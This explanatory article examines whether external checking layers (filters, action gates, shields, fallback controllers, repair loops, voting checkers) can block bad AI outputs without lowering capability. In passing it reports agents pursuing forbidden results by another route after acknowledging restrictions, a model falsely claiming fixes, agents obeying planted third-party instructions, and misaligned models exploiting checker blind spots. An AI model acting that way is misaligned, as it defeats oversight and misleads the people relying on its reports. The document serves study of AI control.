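# Can external governance layers correct an AI's non-compliant or malicious outputs without reducing its upper-bound capability?

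## What does it mean to correct an AI from outside without lowering its best performance?

A large language model is a program that answers requests with text, code or commands. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A developer who dislikes how the model behaves can adjust those numbers further, or can leave them alone and put a control between the model and the world. That control might be a filter that withholds dangerous answers, or a gate that stops an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) from running certain commands. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) makes the same distinction between internal mechanisms, which change the model, and external ones, which constrain its inputs and outputs.

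An outer layer is any mechanism outside the weights that checks a model's outputs or actions and can change, replace or stop them. Advice that the model can ignore hardly counts as one. Li and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5.2 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction, and the agent went ahead despite the restriction in 63% of them. Adding publicly available safety "skills" lowered this only to 58%. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and then worked toward the forbidden result by another route.

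A filter that runs outside a model's weights is an external layer even if the model's own developer operates it. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, compares a developer that oversees its own model to a soccer team officiating its own match, and argues that the judging function must stand apart from the system it judges while staying connected to it at runtime. That argument is about who should hold the authority, which is a separate question.

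External governance layers are meant to remove a model's worst outputs and leave its best ones unchanged. Whether they do is partly an empirical question and partly depends on how we define "best" and "unchanged".

### The parts of a wrapped system

The model receives a request and produces a candidate output. A checker compares the candidate with a policy, the stated rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. The layer may then intervene, so the output delivered to the user may differ from what the model wrote. Some checkers also inspect the request before the model answers.

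A layer can pass a candidate, edit it, send it back for a retry, replace it, or block it. Suppose an employee asks a coding assistant for a script that merges duplicates in a shop's customer database without deleting any records, because the accountants need the old ones. The checker runs each candidate script on a copy of the database and compares the list of records before and after.

If the script moves every order to one surviving record per customer and marks the others as merged, all the old records are still there, and the layer passes the script unchanged. A script might do all this well but end with a line that deletes the duplicates. An editing layer sends it to a corrector, a program or model that rewrites faulty outputs, and the corrector replaces the last line with one that marks the records as merged. A retrying layer returns the script to the model for another attempt, with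 a note that 312 records vanished at the final step. The new script may be better, or it may break something that worked before. A replacing layer delivers a fallback, perhaps a weaker model's script or a stock one that only lists the suspected duplicates for a person to review. A blocking layer delivers a refusal.

If the checker is right, the accountants' records are safe in all these cases, but the amount of the model's work that is kept differs. Suppose the assistant was unusually good at spotting one customer under two spellings of a name. The edited script keeps the benefit of that skill, the refusal loses it, and the quality of the replacement script depends on whatever wrote it.

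Real systems combine these moves. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, built a layer for small models that fail to follow explicit requests about length, format, forbidden words and the like. Fixed rules extract the requests from the user's message, the model answers, a separate checker tests the answer against each request, and a repair step follows if any check fails. The model never decides what the user asked for or whether it complied. Yuan tried retrying the whole answer, patching only the faulty part, and a conservative strategy that adopts a repair only if the result meets every request and otherwise returns the original. This last strategy can return an answer known to be faulty, which is tolerable for an essay that runs short but would not be for the database script. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a similar loop for safety policies, in which an assessor gives a verdict, a rewriter revises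 the response if necessary, and the assessor then judges the revision.

The idea of correcting a system from outside predates language models. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) traces work in computer security from monitors that could only halt a program to "edit automata" that suppress some of its actions and insert others. In that field, a monitor should be sound, meaning that nothing it lets through breaks the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves valid behaviour unchanged.

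### When the checker is wrong

A false positive is an acceptable output that the checker flags, and a false negative is an unacceptable output that it lets through. A cruder checker for the database script might only search the text for the word "delete". It would flag a harmless script whose opening comment reads "this does not delete anything", and it would miss a script that removes records by calling an existing clean-up routine. Running the script on a copy of the database avoids both errors, but it requires making the copy and takes some time.

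When the layer misses a bad output (a false negative), it achieves nothing, because the user gets what the model would have delivered without it. When it flags a good output (a false positive), the harm depends on the intervention. Blocking the output loses the whole answer, while editing it may lose very little.

Even simple-looking requirements produce many errors of both kinds. When Yuan had an AI auditor review 94 verdicts of "violated" on requests about an answer's structure, such as the number of items in a list, only 30 were right. In 49 cases the checker had mismeasured, for instance by failing to recognise a numbered list as a list, and in the other 15 the layer had misread the request. Yuan then rewrote the checker, and it did far better, though on the same cases that had exposed its faults. The layer also makes mistakes before any checking starts. On two sets of requests in unfamiliar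 phrasings, its rules missed 13 of 35 and 6 of 38, so those requests were never checked. In each set the rules also mistook 6 of 40 decoy sentences for requests. Yuan judges this the more serious error because it leads the layer to rewrite an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

### Three kinds of bad output

The difficulty of the checker's job depends on where the bad output comes from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts most AI risks by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI, and in an honest mistake there is none. Bad outputs fall into much the same categories.

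A non-compliant output breaks a stated requirement without anyone intending it to. For example, a model may lose track of an instruction and write a script that deletes records. Many such failures are too small to count as harm. One of the 7-billion-parameter models that Yuan tested broke at least one checkable request on 120 of 329 prompts. Non-compliant outputs are the easiest case for an outer layer because the requirement is explicit, the user would welcome the repair, and the errors aren't designed to exploit gaps in the checker. The layer does have to check the output itself, because a model's account of its own work is poor evidence. In one repair experiment, a model's report listed 25 items as fixed, but 18 of them were not.

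Other outputs are harmful because a user asked for them. The employee might have been an intruder who wants a script that wipes the shop's records, and a competent model would write one that works. Edits and retries help less here, since an answer that still serves the intruder's purpose has not been corrected, so blocking or replacing the output is the more natural response. The user can also keep trying, so a layer that stops most attempts may still fail against a patient person. The output alone often doesn't show whether the user is malicious, because an administrator closing down an old system needs the same script as the intruder. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this point about advanced security and biology work, where the same queries help professionals but could be dangerous coming from malicious users. For such dual-use tasks, a checker needs to know something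 about who is asking.

Other outputs are harmful because the model intends the harm. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and their example is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. In the database case, the assistant would write a script that looks like an ordinary merge but corrupts records the checker doesn't examine. A retry gets the second version from the same misaligned model, and a corrector built on that model has the same problem. The faults may also cluster where the checker is weakest, so a low error rate on ordinary outputs offers little reassurance. Shah and colleagues borrow an approach from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider.

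These categories can overlap. For example, Shah and colleagues note that a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person. Non-compliance can also come from a third party. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted messages in which someone other than the user asked an agent to change the user's task. When an agent received such a message, it obeyed 46% of the time on average. Obeying is non-compliant because it goes against the user's request, but neither the user nor the AI has to be hostile.

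### Floor and ceiling

A system's floor is the worst output it delivers over a stated set of inputs and attempts, including hostile inputs. Its ceiling is the best result it can reach on permitted tasks with good prompting and enough attempts. An average score may not reveal either one.

A model's chance of succeeding at least once in several tries can be much higher than its chance of succeeding every time. If it succeeds on a task with probability *p* at each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 97% and all three times with probability 34%. The 97% is the relevant figure for someone who can keep the best of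 several results, but an airline with three passengers to rebook needs all three attempts to succeed.

Lia and Dipta measured the same spread on real agents, as the gap between the share of tasks an agent solves on all four attempts and the share it solves at least once in four. For GPT-5.6 sol, the gap was 9 points in a clean environment. It widened to 27 points when four hazards were added around the same tasks, including misleading messages and a tool that failed without indicating whether it had completed its action. The share solved at least once also fell, to 44%, compared with 93% solved on a single attempt in the clean environment. So a claim about a floor or a ceiling means little unless it specifies the inputs and environment it covers.

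The bottom of that band is not quite a safety floor, because an agent that fails by stopping to ask a question and one that fails by paying the wrong person both score zero on the task, though only the second does harm. An agent can also break a rule while finishing its task, which is why Lia and Dipta graded violations separately from success.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's capability evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may find a better way to elicit its abilities. A test that finds no loss of capability with an outer layer in place therefore covers only the capability the testers managed to elicit.

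### What "without reducing the upper bound" could mean

Latent capability is what the bare model can do, and delivered capability is what a user obtains through the outer layer. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a philosophical basis for this distinction. On their account, a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Content filters are background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase, and bad light doesn't take away the expert's skill. They also separate the claim that a model can do something from the claim that a user can do it with the model.

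On the weights reading, an outer layer preserves the upper bound if it leaves the model itself unchanged. Every outer layer does this by definition, so the claim that outer layers preserve the upper bound is true but nearly trivial. It also depends partly on a convention about what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin allow that a feature held fixed in every evaluation may count, and a filter that nobody ever removes might qualify.

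At the other extreme, the every-task reading requires that users lose no capability at all. A layer that stops misuse fails this requirement by design. For example, writing a script that destroys someone else's records is a capability, and the layer is meant to keep users from obtaining it. This is an instance of what the safety literature calls capability control.

The permitted-tasks reading falls between these two. Under it, the best result a user can get through the layer is as good as the best result from the bare model on everything the policy allows. This claim could turn out true or false, and the question is used in this sense from here on. A failure would be one form of alignment tax, the performance, time or money given up to make a system behave acceptably. The reading's weakness is that whoever writes the policy decides what counts as permitted. They could make a layer pass by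 forbidding everything it blocks, so the policy has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that the readings can lead to different conclusions. The two products share the same weights, but Fable 5 adds classifiers (programs that sort requests into categories) and sends flagged requests to an older model. It scores close to Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and close to the older model where they do. There is no loss under the weights reading and an obvious one under the every-task reading. Under the permitted-tasks reading, we can't tell whether there is a loss until someone works out how many of the flagged requests were legitimate.

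### The rival answers

Some people think an external layer can correct an AI without lowering its best performance, because faults are often local and the layer can fix or stop them and let the rest through. Others think any layer strict enough to matter will also stop good work, which reduces the AI's capability as far as the user is concerned. A third view is that it depends on what the layer can check, which is easy for a record count and hard for the hidden purpose of a long plan. Still others argue that the layer fails when it is most needed. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between an AI and its overseer widens, and the worst outputs of the most capable systems would do the most damage.

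## Why might an outer layer improve the worst outputs and leave the best untouched?

If an outer layer delivers every good output unchanged and replaces every bad one with something no worse, then no output gets worse, including the worst and the best.

### The argument and its assumptions

Let *m* be the model's candidate, *f* the fallback, and *v* the value of an output as the policy's author sees it. The layer delivers *m* if the checker passes it and *f* if the checker flags it. We assume that the layer is sound and transparent, so the checker flags exactly the candidates that break the policy, and the fallback obeys the policy. We also assume that *v*(*f*) ≥ *v*(*m*) whenever *m* breaks the policy.

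The layer delivers *m* unchanged if it complies with the policy, and otherwise delivers *f*, which is worth at least as much as *m*. This holds for every request and every try, so the layer can't reduce the lowest value over a set of requests or the highest value over repeated tries.

Transparency protects the best outputs, because an excellent answer that the checker wrongly flags is replaced by a fallback. Soundness, or catching every bad output, improves the worst ones, but the inequality holds without it because a missed output is left unchanged. So a checker that misses some bad outputs but never flags good ones adds only delay and expense, while one that catches every bad output can still do a lot of damage if it also flags many good ones.

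The argument also depends on whose values *v* records. The intruder in the database example would prefer the script to a refusal. The refusal counts as an improvement only because *v* ranks outputs as the policy's author does. That ranking fits the permitted-tasks reading of "upper bound".

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example in which an outer layer works completely. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one, BubbleSort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any, since otherwise it could return a sorted list of the wrong items. When it finishes, a checker tests in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever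 program is used as the fast one, and Sha notes that even a person could take its place.

Checking a sorted list takes much less work than sorting it. For a million items, a good sorting program needs roughly 20 million comparisons and the check needs just under a million, so checking adds about 5%. BubbleSort can need 500 billion, but it runs only when the fast program's output fails the check. Users therefore always get a correct answer, and they get it at nearly full speed whenever the fast program works.

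Sorting satisfies five assumptions that many other tasks don't:

- The policy is decidable, meaning that a program can tell in every case whether an output obeys it.
- The checker has no false positives.
- A safe fallback exists for every situation, and it is no worse than what it replaces.
- There is enough time to run the check and, if necessary, the fallback.
- The model behaves the same with the layer as without it.

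Computer security and control theory have worked on each of these for decades, mostly with programs and machines much simpler than a language model.

### Which policies can a monitor enforce?

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program one step at a time and halt it when the next step would break the policy. It shows that such monitors can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. For a rule to be a safety property, we must be able to judge each run by itself, every violation must show up after finitely many steps, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation.

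His simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which any attempt to send a message halts the program.

Some rules require an action, such as the rule that a seller must deliver once a customer has paid. A monitor can never establish that the seller has broken this rule, because the seller might still deliver. It can block everything else the seller tries to do in the meantime, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. A layer that only blocks actions may therefore keep an agent from doing harm, but it can't make the agent do its job.

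Schneider also pointed out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces a looser one, since forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, because even a monitor that forbids everything is sound. In practice, it is tempting to make the rule stricter than intended, because a monitor can often express only a cruder rule than the one its author has in mind.

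*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls enforcement "conservative" if it is sound but perhaps not transparent, and observes that a monitor that outputs nothing enforces any policy in this sense. Transparency rules out such a monitor because it requires legal runs to come out unaltered. An edit automaton can suppress and insert actions, so it can hold back every action until the run so far is legal and then release the whole batch. In this way it can transparently enforce any policy that a program can check on a finite run.

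Their example is a market where customers take apples and pay for them. If a customer takes apples before paying, the automaton holds that action back. If the customer then pays immediately, it emits both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and discards the attempt. A monitor that could only suppress actions couldn't do this, because it would have to allow or block the taking before knowing whether payment would follow.

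Holding actions back works only if the delay does no harm. Many programs need the result of one action before they can choose the next, so the monitor has to approve each action before the next one. Ligatti and colleagues proved that the extra powers add nothing under this condition, at least for a program that might attempt any sequence of actions, because every kind of monitor they studied can then enforce only safety properties.

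This matters for AI because a chatbot's answer is easy to hold back until a checker has read all of it, but an agent that sends emails and moves money has to act in order to continue, and often can't undo an action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a matching result for agents. A gate that rules on each action before it happens can soundly and transparently enforce only those safety properties whose violations it can recognise from the information it has. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", for example, because it would have to release an irreversible payment before knowing whether the confirmation will come.

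Within these limits the guarantee is strong. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a monitor sound without assuming anything about how the language model behaves. The proof does assume that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly identifies each one. These conditions are hard to meet. Schneider warned that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including ways buried deep in the system, and that the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor.

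Some rules also can't be checked exactly. Ray's running example is an assistant with a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on emailing personal data to strangers. Checking the cap takes only arithmetic and a trusted clock. But whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the gate has to rely on a judge that is sometimes wrong.

### How little can a layer interfere?

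Even with perfect information, a layer may have to forbid steps that are harmless in themselves. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) divides events into those a supervisor can disable and those it can't, such as a machine breaking down. If an event the supervisor can't disable could turn a harmless situation into a violation, the supervisor has to keep the system out of that situation.

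They proved that, in their basic model, one supervisor is less restrictive than all the others. If two sets of behaviour can each be enforced by a supervisor, so can their union, so there is a largest enforceable set. The "minimally restrictive" supervisor permits that whole set, though the set may be empty. In some extensions of the model, with communication delays or simultaneous events, no such supervisor exists.

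Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. In the minimally restrictive solution, either animal may leave first. If the cat goes, the mouse stays locked in its room while the cat roams the rest of the maze. If the mouse goes, the cat stays locked in, and the mouse gets the three rooms from which it can return. No supervisor could give them more freedom and still meet both requirements, but each animal loses access to some places it could otherwise have gone. A minimally restrictive supervisor can therefore still take away some freedom, though no more than its guarantee requires.

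*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied these ideas to agents that learn by trial and error. Its "shield" either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or overrides any unsafe choice the agent makes.

The construction is easiest to follow in a smaller example. A robot is on a three-by-three grid, with squares numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, row by row. At each step it moves one square north, south, east or west. Square 9 is a pit. Square 6, directly above the pit, is icy, and a robot that steps onto it may slide into the pit whatever it does next.

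1. Write down the rule (never enter the pit) and a model that lists, for each square and each move, every place where the robot might end up.
2. Mark the squares where the rule is already broken. Here that is square 9.
3. Mark every square from which no move is certain to avoid the marked ones. Square 6 qualifies because of the ice.
4. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. Squares 3, 5 and 8 border on danger, but each has a safe way out, so the marking stops here.
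5. While the robot runs, allow only moves that are certain to end on an unmarked square. On square 5 the shield allows north, south and west, and blocks east.

A checker that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the move east, because standing on ice breaks no rule. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before anything visibly goes wrong.

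They also proved that the shield interferes as little as it can. For every action it blocks, there is some world consistent with the model in which that action creates a chance of a later violation, no matter what the agent does afterwards. But the actual world may be different, so the shield can block actions that are in fact safe. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that, once open, must stay open for three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second and possibly nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. On a day when water leaves as fast as it arrives, the shield would still forbid opening it at 95 litres, even though doing so would be safe.

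The same caution can make a goal unreachable. If a wall separates squares 2 and 3 of the small grid, the only route to square 3 crosses the ice. The shield then blocks the robot from ever reaching square 3, even if the ice sends only one robot in a thousand into the pit. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on how much risk the policy's author would accept. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continues research on shields that limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out entirely.

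Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every setting they tested. They used a 9-by-9 grid with bombs and a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only robots without a shield ended up with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run. In a submarine video game, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's performance didn't change.

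In the larger grid, however, a robot found the best path only if it submitted its top three moves in order, so that the shield could pick the first safe one, and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. Shielded robots that submitted a single move, or that received penalties, settled on a worse path. All of these shields kept the robot equally safe, so the difference came from how closely an override followed the robot's preferences and what the robot learned from it. The experiments also took place under easier conditions than most applications of language models, because the grid shields had an exact model of their world and the agents could adapt to the shield by learning with it in place.

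### What if the system can't simply stop?

Refusing is a tolerable fallback for a chatbot, but an aircraft in flight needs some command at every moment, and withholding one may be the most dangerous option.

Sha's answer is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

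Unlike in the sorting example, often nobody can tell whether the complex controller's command in Simplex is correct. But it may still be possible to tell whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can handle. The layer rejects the command if it might not, and otherwise allows it. Mediocre and even mistaken commands can get through, but the system can recover from them.

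The same thinking suggests that a layer around an AI agent can be more lenient with actions that can be undone. If an agent edits files under version control, a person can restore the old version after a bad edit. There is therefore less reason to block edits that merely look odd than to block the deletion of a database's only copy, which can't be undone.

The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers of this kind. The normal one is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. This restriction is sensible for an airliner, but it limits the system's best performance, because it would rule out any manoeuvre that the normal controller could fly safely but the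 secondary one couldn't recover from. A weaker fallback leaves the stronger system less room to outperform it.

The fallback can fail too. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component runs in time and works despite every fault engineers have planned for. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can violate the last condition. A damaged aircraft may respond differently to its controls, so the original fallback may no longer work.

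For some questions, the layer can supply the correct answer instead of a fallback. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) looks at language models that hand a problem to a formal solver and then put its verdict into words. If the model's conclusion doesn't match the verdict, an enforcer can replace it with the right one. The paper proves that a perfect detector of such mismatches exists exactly when a sound enforcer does, because either one must be able to compute the right conclusion. This correction loses no capability, but it applies only to the part of the answer that didn't need the model.

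### Does blocking help or hurt an agent?

The two-case argument treats the candidates as fixed. But when the layer rejects an agent's action, the agent sees the rejection and does something else, which may be better or worse.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents on a simulated airline help desk whose software carries out any well-formed command, even one that company policy forbids. 78% of the agents' failures left the database in a wrong state without triggering an error message. Reddy and colleagues added four gates, small programs that read the database and compare each proposed change with an explicit rule. One gate blocks the cancellation of a booking whose fare doesn't allow it. When a gate rejects a change, the agent receives the reason and can try again.

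With the gates, the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks. A second set of runs with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate intervened, on which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result rests on one set of runs, and the plausible gain ranges from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

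So an outer layer can increase what an agent gets done, which is more than the two-case argument implies. But the gates added little in a retail version of the test, where the software already refused forbidden changes. Their accuracy also varied widely. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its interventions and accounted for nearly all of the gain, while another gate was right only 5% of the time.

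Ray's experiments went less well. He ran a small agent through 949 episodes that included attacks on it, first with no gate and then with gates in which another small language model judged each action. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks still succeeded.

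Ray compared outcomes task by task on a subset of 389. With the lenient gate, 29 attacks went from success to failure and 22 went from failure to success. Ray takes the 22 new successes as proof that the gate changed what the agent did next, so the assumption that a model behaves the same when wrapped is false here.

He also gives a theoretical example of why this is hard to foresee. Two agents behave identically without a gate, and the judge assesses their actions equally well. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish the two agents, so finding out how a gate affects an agent requires running the agent with the gate.

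The checkers probably explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Reddy and colleagues' best gate applied an exact rule to a database, whereas Ray's had to judge meaning. The studies also used different tasks and agents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What do small error rates cost?

A checker that judges the meaning of an output usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the layer steps in. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more good work. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that this trade-off has a limit when each decision is made on its own. For any given information and tolerated rate of misses, there is a lowest achievable rate of false positives, and no combination of checkers using the same information can go below it. Better information, such as knowing who is asking, can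 lower that limit.

The share of a checker's flags that are mistakes depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its checker catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About two thirds of its flags are mistakes, even though both of its error rates look low. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, there would be about 21 false alarms for every harmful request stopped.

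The worst outputs have improved less than one might expect from a 95% block rate. Harm is much rarer than before, but any of the five that got through may be as bad as the worst of the 95 that were blocked. If the misses are random, someone who makes the same harmful request 14 times has a better than even chance of getting through at least once.

Suppose flagged requests go to a weaker model whose answers are worth 70% of the strong model's. Harmless users then lose an average of 2% × 30% = 0.6% of the value they would have had, which hardly anyone would notice if it were spread evenly. But the loss falls entirely on the 198 users whose requests are flagged, who lose 30% each.

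Those 198 are unlikely to be a random sample of the harmless requests. A checker that looks for dangerous biology will mostly flag requests from biologists. Suppose 200 of the harmless requests are about advanced virology and account for 150 of the false flags.

| Harmless requests | Number | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced virology | 200 | 150 | 75% | 22.5% |
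| Everything else | 9,700 | 48 | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| All | 9,900 | 198 | 2% | 0.6% |

The bottom row is the same as before. A developer who reports only that row could truthfully say that the layer reduces the service's value to harmless users by 0.6%, even though it reduces the value to virologists by more than a fifth.

Whether their ceiling has fallen depends on why the checker errs. If false flags were random and independent, a user could just ask again. At a 2% rate, two false flags in a row would happen once in 2,500 cases, and even at 75%, about two thirds of users would get through at least once in four tries. Random false positives therefore lower the average but barely affect the best result a patient user can get. But a checker that flags requests because of their subject will probably flag them every time. For the virologists behind those 150 requests, asking again doesn't help,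 and the best result they can get is the weaker model's best.

A fallback model that is 70% as useful as the strong model on average may be less useful than that to the users who are switched to it. It might give slightly worse answers to every question, or it might answer seven questions in ten perfectly and fail on the three hardest. In the second case, a virologist with one of those three questions, who had the most reason to want the strong model, gets none of its benefit.

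## When can a layer repair a faulty answer instead of withholding it?

Repairing an answer can preserve more of the model's work than withholding it, but only if the layer can find the fault and fix it without changing the rest. Faults are easiest to find when a program can check the requirement.

### Requirements a program can check

Suppose a user wants a summary in five points, under 300 characters, that avoids a certain word. A program can count the points and characters and search for the word. If an answer fails, a repair loop sends it back to the model with a note such as "412 characters, limit 300".

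Yuan, whose layer for small models works this way, doesn't claim that the loop is new and credits several earlier systems. In CRITIC (2024), a model corrects itself with feedback from external tools. In Divide-Verify-Refine (DVR, 2025), the model splits an instruction into single constraints and picks a tool to check each one. The tools return comments with exact numbers, which the model uses to rewrite its answer. Yuan's main contribution is measuring the loop's gains and the damage it does.

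The tests covered four Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 329 Chinese prompts containing 673 checkable requests. One was a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Yuan ran every prompt with and without the layer and counted the answers that met all the requests the layer had read.

| Model | Compliant without layer | Compliant with layer | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
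| 3B | 167 | 233 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B | 209 | 263 | 57 | 3 |
| 14B | 215 | 268 | 54 | 1 |
| 7B reasoning | 170 | 217 | 53 | 6 |

These figures come from the corrected version of Yuan's checker, and none of the gains is plausibly due to chance. The few losses probably occurred because the layer, which counts characters while the model writes, was still counting punctuation after the corrected checker had stopped. When Yuan fixed this and reran the tests, the 7B model reached 284 compliant answers and no model lost any.

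To test whether a second attempt would help without the layer's specific feedback, Yuan told each model to answer again and meet all the requirements, without naming the one it had missed. The 7B model gained 12 compliant answers and lost 10, and the reasoning model gained 16 and lost 10. Neither change is distinguishable from chance. So the specific feedback seems to matter, although the layer's character counting also contributed and the experiment can't separate their effects.

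Even with the layer, the 7B model failed to follow at least one request on 66 of the 329 prompts. The benefit may also be much smaller in ordinary use. In Yuan's earlier samples of real Chinese conversations, the effect was close to zero, mainly because people rarely make such explicit requests.

### Meeting the requirement and spoiling the answer

Reading and checking took less than 0.04 seconds per prompt. Rewriting added 43% to 66% to the generation time. The 14B model, for example, needed 13 seconds on top of its usual 25.

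The repairs also made many usable answers unusable. Yuan took 60 answers from the 3B model and 60 from the 14B model, all to prompts where the layer had intervened, and had two AI annotators judge whether each version was usable. Rewriting the whole answer made 52% to 78% of the originally usable answers unusable, depending on the model and the annotator. Patching only the faulty part did so for 41% to 65%, and the conservative strategy, which adopts a repair only if the repaired answer meets every request, for 21% to 28%. No strategy made more than three unusable answers usable in any sample.

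In another test, the annotators looked at 90 prompts and marked every answer a user could accept. One annotator accepted the fully rewritten answer but not the original on 30 prompts, and the reverse on 26. The other annotator's counts were 16 and 22. The patching and conservative strategies did no better overall, and none of the three consistently beat the bare model. The layer did better when answers shorter than the user had asked for counted as unacceptable, but most of the differences could still have been chance. The layer clearly made answers more compliant, but Yuan couldn't show that any of the three strategies made them more acceptable.

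A weakness of transparency is that it protects an answer only if the answer passes every check. An excellent essay that runs 20 characters over its limit fails, and a full rewrite puts the rest of the essay at risk, including qualities no checker measures. Deleting 20 characters is safer than asking a small model for a new essay, so keeping edits small helps preserve the original model's upper-bound capability.

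Some requests can't be met because they contradict each other or the layer has misread them. In three such cases, the reasoning model kept going over the same reasoning until it used up its budget, and the user got an empty answer. Yuan's rules can detect many contradictions in advance, and a better layer would ask the user which request to drop.

### Checking several times and starting again

A program can't check whether an answer is sycophantic or gives away a secret, so layers often use another language model as the checker. This model makes mistakes, and an obvious remedy is to use several checkers.

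Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call their version "repeated checking with regeneration". A model writes a draft and *n* checkers vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the layer delivers the draft. Otherwise it throws the draft away and the model writes a new one from scratch, until one passes. If a checker approves a given draft with probability *a*, and the checkers vote independently, the draft passes with probability

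Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*^*i* (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers out of *n*.

The formula is simplest when approval must be unanimous (*k* = *n*). If each checker misses a bad draft with probability *m* and flags a good one with probability *f*, a bad draft gets past all of them with probability *m*^*n*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. But the probability that at least one checker flags a good draft is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, which also grows with *n*.

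Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a model's drafts are bad, *m* is 20% and *f* is 5%.

| Checkers | Bad drafts passed | Good drafts flagged | Bad share of delivered answers | Drafts per delivered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% | 0.23% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% | 0.01% | 1.62 |

With five checkers, users would lose almost a quarter of the good answers if the system refused whenever a draft was rejected. If it regenerates the answer instead, users mostly just wait longer, because a model that has written one good draft can usually write another. Requiring fewer checkers to approve a draft also reduces false alarms, but it lets more bad answers through.

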